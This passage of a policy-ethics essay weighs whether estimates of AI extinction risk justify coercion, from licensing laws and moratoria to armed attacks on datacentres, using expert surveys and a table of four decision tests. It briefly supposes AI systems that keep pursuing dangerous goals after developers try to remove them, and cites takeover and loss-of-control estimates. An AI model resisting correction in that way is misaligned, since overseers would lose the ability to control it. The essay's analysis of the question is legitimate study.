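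Scher and colleagues call a 10 percent chance of extinction unacceptable. They think it is far above the threshold, which is a narrower claim than saying any plausible risk is above it. They say bans are usually not the best way to deal with dangerous technologies, and they compare AI with industries that take strict precautions against risks hundreds of times less likely.

Häggström considers a much smaller risk, a one in a million chance that a new AI model kills everyone. That would mean about 8,000 deaths in expectation, which he calls "an awful lot of corpses to build a single technical product on". Even so, he won't declare the risk forbidden on the basis of that calculation alone. He thinks that crossing a street has more than a 10⁻³⁰ chance of setting off a global catastrophe, much as wrong turns and chance meetings in Sarajevo led to the First World War. Some estimates of how many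 people might ever live are so large that even a 10⁻³⁰ risk would mean trillions of lives lost in expectation, so a rule based only on expected deaths would also forbid crossing a street.

The argument would also have justified coercion against many risks that turned out to be nothing. Before the first nuclear test in 1945, physicists could not completely rule out that the explosion would ignite the atmosphere. Three of them studied the question and found ignition very unlikely, but they still called further work "highly desirable" in their report. One can think that the physicists should have waited without thinking that anyone who read their calculations was entitled to bomb the test site.

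People can use the same reasoning against stopping AI. Aaronson accepts a 2 percent risk because AI might save humanity from other dangers. The Lifeboat Foundation's *AI Doom Calculator*, an online tool, makes a pause look almost certain to kill everyone. It assumes that a pause drives 12 labs into secrecy and that each has a 38 percent chance of building an AI that causes disaster. The chance that at least one does is then 1 − 0.62¹², or 99.7 percent.

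It is hard to believe that every secret lab would reach superintelligence despite a ban, or that under open development one lab's success would protect everyone from the other labs' failures. But it is quite plausible that a ban has a small chance of backfiring and causing extinction. Someone who thinks that any plausible chance of extinction outweighs everything else would therefore have to forbid the ban as well as the AI.

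We can resolve this by comparing the sizes of the risks. In the Forecasting Research Institute's 2026 panel, the median expert put the risk of a global catastrophe from all causes by 2100 at 15 percent if AI progress is rapid, with AI accounting for most of that risk. If progress is slow, the median risk from AI is 2 percent and AI's median share of the total risk is about 30 percent, which suggests a total of roughly 7 percent. These experts therefore seem to expect rapid progress to add more danger than it removes. Dividing one median by another is crude, and the figures are for catastrophe rather than extinction. Still, this comparison gives a much better reason to slow AI down than the mere possibility of extinction.

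A defender could also say that "plausible" excludes any probability below some level, such as 0.1 percent. That would deal with the remote risks, but it would make the answer another probability cut-off, and the defender would have to explain why the cut-off is 0.1 percent.

### What the experts agree on

Governments often act on scientific findings that most citizens can't check. This suggests another argument:

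1. A government may coerce people on the basis of a factual judgement that the relevant experts share.
2. The relevant experts agree that the risk of extinction from AI is high enough to justify coercion.
3. They also agree that the coercion would remove enough of that risk.

Scher and colleagues rely partly on an argument of this kind. They write that there is broad consensus in the field that catastrophe from misaligned AI is a significant threat that should be addressed. They cite, among other evidence, the 2023 survey of AI researchers, in which 38 percent gave at least a 10 percent chance to an extremely bad outcome if AI comes to outperform humans at every task. That is a large share, but the other 62 percent gave a lower figure, so there was no consensus that the chance is at least 10 percent.

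Experts have agreed mainly that the risk deserves attention. The best-known example is the Center for AI Safety's *Statement on AI Extinction Risk*, which hundreds of prominent people signed in 2023. It calls for making the reduction of extinction risk from AI a global priority, alongside pandemics and nuclear war. It gives no probability, so someone who put the risk at 0.1 percent and wanted only more money for research could sign it. The employees who signed *Pacing the Frontier* agreed on developing the tools for a slowdown, also without naming a probability.

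Researchers agree less once the questions become more specific. Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026) interviewed 25 leading researchers from AI companies and universities for *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*. Twenty named automating AI research as one of the most severe and urgent risks from AI. But they disagreed about when it would happen and how to govern it, and the academics were more sceptical that it would lead to explosive growth. In the University College London survey, only 3 percent of AI researchers gave existential risk as their main worry.

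There is no agreement on the probability itself. *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk* describes a project whose organisers chose 22 domain experts and generalist forecasters because they disagreed. The concerned group put the chance of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 at 20 percent, more than 160 times the sceptical group's estimate of 0.12 percent. Because of how the participants were chosen, the gap doesn't show how divided experts are in general, but it does show how far apart well-informed people can be.

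People can agree that a risk is too high without agreeing on its probability. *What 111 National Security Practitioners and Policymakers Actually Think About Artificial Intelligence* discusses a survey by the Institute for Security and Technology, an American think tank. Over half of the respondents said that the risk of a catastrophe through loss of control was at or above the level they would accept. One of them might accept 1 percent and expect 2, while another might accept 10 percent and expect 20. Asking people to compare the risk with what they would accept is more useful for policy than asking only for their p(doom), because the answer reflects their tolerance for the risk. But finding a risk unacceptable is a much weaker judgment than supporting bombing to prevent it.

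The same survey found something much closer to a consensus about coercion in cybersecurity. According to IST's *Safety Takes a Back Seat*, 42 respondents answered a separate set of questions on that subject, and 93 percent favoured mandatory regulation of the risks.

An expert consensus could justify coercion to prevent extinction only if experts agreed about the same outcome over the same period, and most of them thought a particular measure would reduce the risk by more than the cut-off for that measure. A median slightly above the cut-off isn't enough, since nearly half of the experts' estimates could still be below it. None of the surveys discussed so far asked how much a given law or treaty would reduce the risk.

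Experts already agree enough to support a milder policy. *AI as Normal Technology* reports that three-quarters of the AI experts in the 2022 tournament put the chance of extinction by 2100 at 0.25 percent or more. Spread evenly over the years to 2100, a risk of that size gives each person at least a 1 in 31,000 chance of dying from it each year. A 1 in 31,000 risk is about three times the British benchmark for people living near a new nuclear power station, but below the limit for large industrial plants in general. A government that wanted to regulate AI as strictly as new reactors could therefore cite a large majority of these experts, including many who think extinction is very unlikely.

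Some people want expert consensus before AI development continues, rather than before a government stops it. Scher and colleagues cite a statement from late 2025, signed by tens of thousands of people, that calls for a ban on superintelligence until there is strong public support and broad scientific consensus that development will be safe and controllable. Under this rule, disagreement among experts keeps the ban in place, whereas under the argument above it prevents the government from imposing one. There is currently no expert consensus that superintelligence would be safe, or that it would probably kill everyone, so the result depends on who has to wait for consensus. Putting the burden on developers is reasonable when the coercion falls mainly on them, but the rule needs to specify how much agreement is enough. Otherwise, a small group of experts who remain worried could keep the ban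 in place indefinitely.

### No estimate

People who think no estimate can justify coercion have at least three reasons. Some think the constraint against coercion holds however high the risk is, some think the estimates are too poorly supported, and some think coercion wouldn't help. Each should be able to say what evidence would change their mind, or admit that none would.

An absolutist about killing innocent people can easily admit that no estimate would change their answer. If killing a night worker at a datacentre is always wrong, it is wrong whether the chance of extinction is 5 percent or 95 percent. Only evidence about the attack itself could matter, such as evidence that the datacentre is empty.

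But one can rarely be certain that a building is empty. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy raises the question of how someone who thinks killing an innocent person is always wrong should judge acts that carry only a small risk of it. An absolutist who forbids every such risk has to forbid police cars, because driving them carries one. Permitting small risks requires a cut-off, which may be just as arbitrary as those used by threshold deontologists. The absolutist can still refuse to order a strike that would almost certainly kill someone.

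The objection that the numbers are too weak has become more common since Hubinger's post. In *Stop trusting the extinction math*, Shendruk (2026) argues that the AI industry's favourite statistic has no data behind it and distracts from what is really happening. She also unintentionally shows how easily such an estimate changes as people repeat it. She restates Hubinger's "within the next decade" as "by 2030", which would concentrate the risk in a much shorter period.

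In "AI as Normal Technology," Narayanan and Kapoor write that a 10 percent chance of extinction over a few decades would obviously be high enough to make it a top priority for society, but they object that nobody has justified such an estimate. It is less clear what would justify one. They accept estimates of the risk from asteroids, but they think there is little evidence that could change anyone's beliefs about extinction from AI in either direction. If they mean that no such evidence could appear before a disaster, then no estimate could change their verdict on coercion, and their position is in practice as absolute as Kant's.

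Narayanan and Kapoor don't have to go that far. They could say in advance which results would make them take a high estimate seriously. One might be that AI systems in controlled tests keep pursuing dangerous goals after developers repeatedly try to remove those goals. Another might be that forecasters correctly predicted a series of smaller losses of control. Neither result would give a precise probability of extinction, but a government could explain to the public why it was acting on either one. Narayanan and Kapoor acknowledge that concrete evidence may come too late, so they would have to choose results that could appear well before a system was able to kill everyone.

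People who think coercion wouldn't help are making a prediction about particular measures, and evidence can change that prediction more easily. CNA's *Why AI leaders are calling for a slowdown* (2026) reports one expert's view that a slowdown may be harder to agree on than arms control was for the United States and the Soviet Union. That may be true, but those two countries did sign several treaties. Scher and colleagues think that if the United States paused alone, a Chinese company would catch up in about six months. If the United States and China paused together without enforcing the pause elsewhere, they expect another country to catch up in perhaps a couple of years. A sceptic who takes these figures as proof that a pause is useless should change her mind if researchers find a way to make AI much safer in six months, or if a trial shows that inspectors can reliably find hidden chips.

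### Seven estimates and four tests

Much of this disagreement comes from people using different tests without saying so. The table applies four such tests to the same estimates. The expected-harm test requires coercion to prevent at least one million deaths in expectation, which means reducing extinction risk by at least about 0.012 percentage points. The other three require it to reduce the risk by at least 1, 10 or 50 percentage points. "Yes" means the coercion passes whether it removes all of the risk or only half.

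The lowest estimate comes from *Dispersion in the extinction risk predictions*, an analysis of the 2022 tournament. Among forecasters who gave an answer above zero, about one in twenty put the annual risk of extinction from AI at 1.2 in 100 million or less, which adds up to about one in a million by 2100.

| Estimate | Source and outcome | One million expected deaths | 1 percent | 10 percent | 50 percent |
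|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One in a million | *Dispersion in the extinction risk predictions*: lowest twentieth of non-zero forecasts, AI extinction by 2100 | No | No | No | No |
| 0.38 percent | AI as Normal Technology: median superforecaster in the tournament, AI extinction by 2100 | Yes | No | No | No |
| 3 percent | The same: median AI expert | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| 5 percent | Kestin and Soares: median AI researcher in 2023, extinction or severe disempowerment from AI, no date | Yes | Yes | No | No |
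| 16.2 percent | The same: mean | Yes | Yes | Only if it removes all the risk | No |
| 25 percent | 2026 Summit on Existential Security: median, extinction or disempowerment from any cause by 2100 | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| 95 percent | The same: highest answer | Yes | Yes | Yes | Only if it removes all the risk |

These estimates cover different events, but the table treats them all as estimates of extinction from AI. This overstates the case for coercion in the last four rows, where the estimates include disempowerment that might kill nobody. The two summit figures also include disasters unrelated to AI. If only a quarter of the summit's 25 percent were extinction from AI, the figure would be about 6 percent and fail the 10 percent test.

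Switching tests changes the verdict more often than switching between mainstream estimates. If coercion removes all the risk, judging two of the five estimates from 0.38 to 25 percent by the same test gives different verdicts in 10 of 40 possible combinations, or 25 percent. Judging one estimate by two tests gives different verdicts in 17 of 30, or 57 percent. If coercion removes half the risk, the proportions are 20 and 60 percent.

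The choice of test matters so much because the reductions in risk that the tests require differ by a factor of about 4,000, while the highest of the five estimates is only 66 times the lowest. For someone who had already narrowed the tests to the 1 and 10 percent cut-offs and expected coercion to remove all the risk, the estimate would matter slightly more than the test. Changing the estimate would change the verdict in 10 of 20 comparisons, and changing the test would change it in 2 of 5. But people who argue about p(doom) rarely say which cut-off they use, so they may dispute whether the risk is 3 or 5 percent even though both figures give the same verdict on all four tests.

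The tests at either end also show how extreme some positions are. An estimate of one in a million fails the expected-harm test, so anyone who would coerce people on that basis has a much lower threshold than a million deaths. In *We Won't Know the Answers to AI's Most Important Questions*, Irving (2026) puts the chance that everyone dies at about 50 percent. Under a 50 percent cut-off, even he could support coercion only if it removed all the risk.

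### A licence, a moratorium and an armed attack

Different kinds of coercion need different tests. Even the expected-harm test in the table is too strict for a licensing law, because nobody thinks a million lives must be at stake before a government can license a power station. Even so, every estimate passes that test except the one-in-a-million estimate. At that estimate, each person's yearly risk would be about 1 in 80 million, far below the level Britain's safety regulator regards as broadly acceptable, so extinction would be a poor reason to require a licence.

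New York City has been considering such a law. According to 高's *“AI风险吹哨人”作证*, a Chinese-language article about an October 2026 council hearing, the proposal would ban companies from selling or deploying an AI system in the city until outside experts had reviewed it. It would also require an emergency stop switch and set a $25,000 fine for breaking either rule. At the hearing, Coxon put the chance of losing control of AI at more than half, and Alex Turner, formerly of Google DeepMind, put the chance of an AI takeover at about a third.

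The council could pass the law without believing either of them. A $25,000 fine might do little to deter a large AI company. If the law removed only a thousandth of a 5 percent risk, it would prevent 410,000 deaths in expectation, which is less than the million the test requires. But it would be absurd to reject such a small fine because it would save only 410,000 lives.

**A moratorium** restricts developers much more and delays the benefits of AI for everyone else, so the 1 percent test is reasonable to try. A moratorium that removes only half the risk passes on the AI experts' estimate of 3 percent, but even one that removes all of it fails on the superforecasters' 0.38 percent. If a moratorium would remove only a tenth of the risk, it fails on the AI researchers' median of 5 percent, which gives a reduction of half a percentage point, and passes on their mean of 16.2 percent, which gives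 a reduction of 1.6 points. The result would then depend on which average from the same survey the government used.

**For an armed attack on a datacentre** in a country outside a treaty, many people would want the risk to fall by at least 10 percentage points. Among the mainstream estimates, only 16.2 and 25 percent are high enough to allow that, and at 16.2 percent the attack would have to remove well over half of the risk. An attack is unlikely to remove that much, because it has to be judged by what it adds to sanctions and inspections. If it removed a tenth of the risk, the reduction would be too small even at the summit's highest estimate of 95 percent, where it would be 9.5 percentage points.

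The expected-harm test gives a different answer. Suppose the attack again has a 1 percent chance of starting a war that kills a tenth of humanity, or 8.2 million expected deaths. At the AI experts' estimate of 3 percent, removing a tenth of the risk would prevent 24.6 million expected deaths, so the attack would save 16.4 million lives on balance and pass the test. Someone using this test could therefore support the attack at 3 percent, while someone with a 10 percent cut-off would have to oppose it even at 95 percent.
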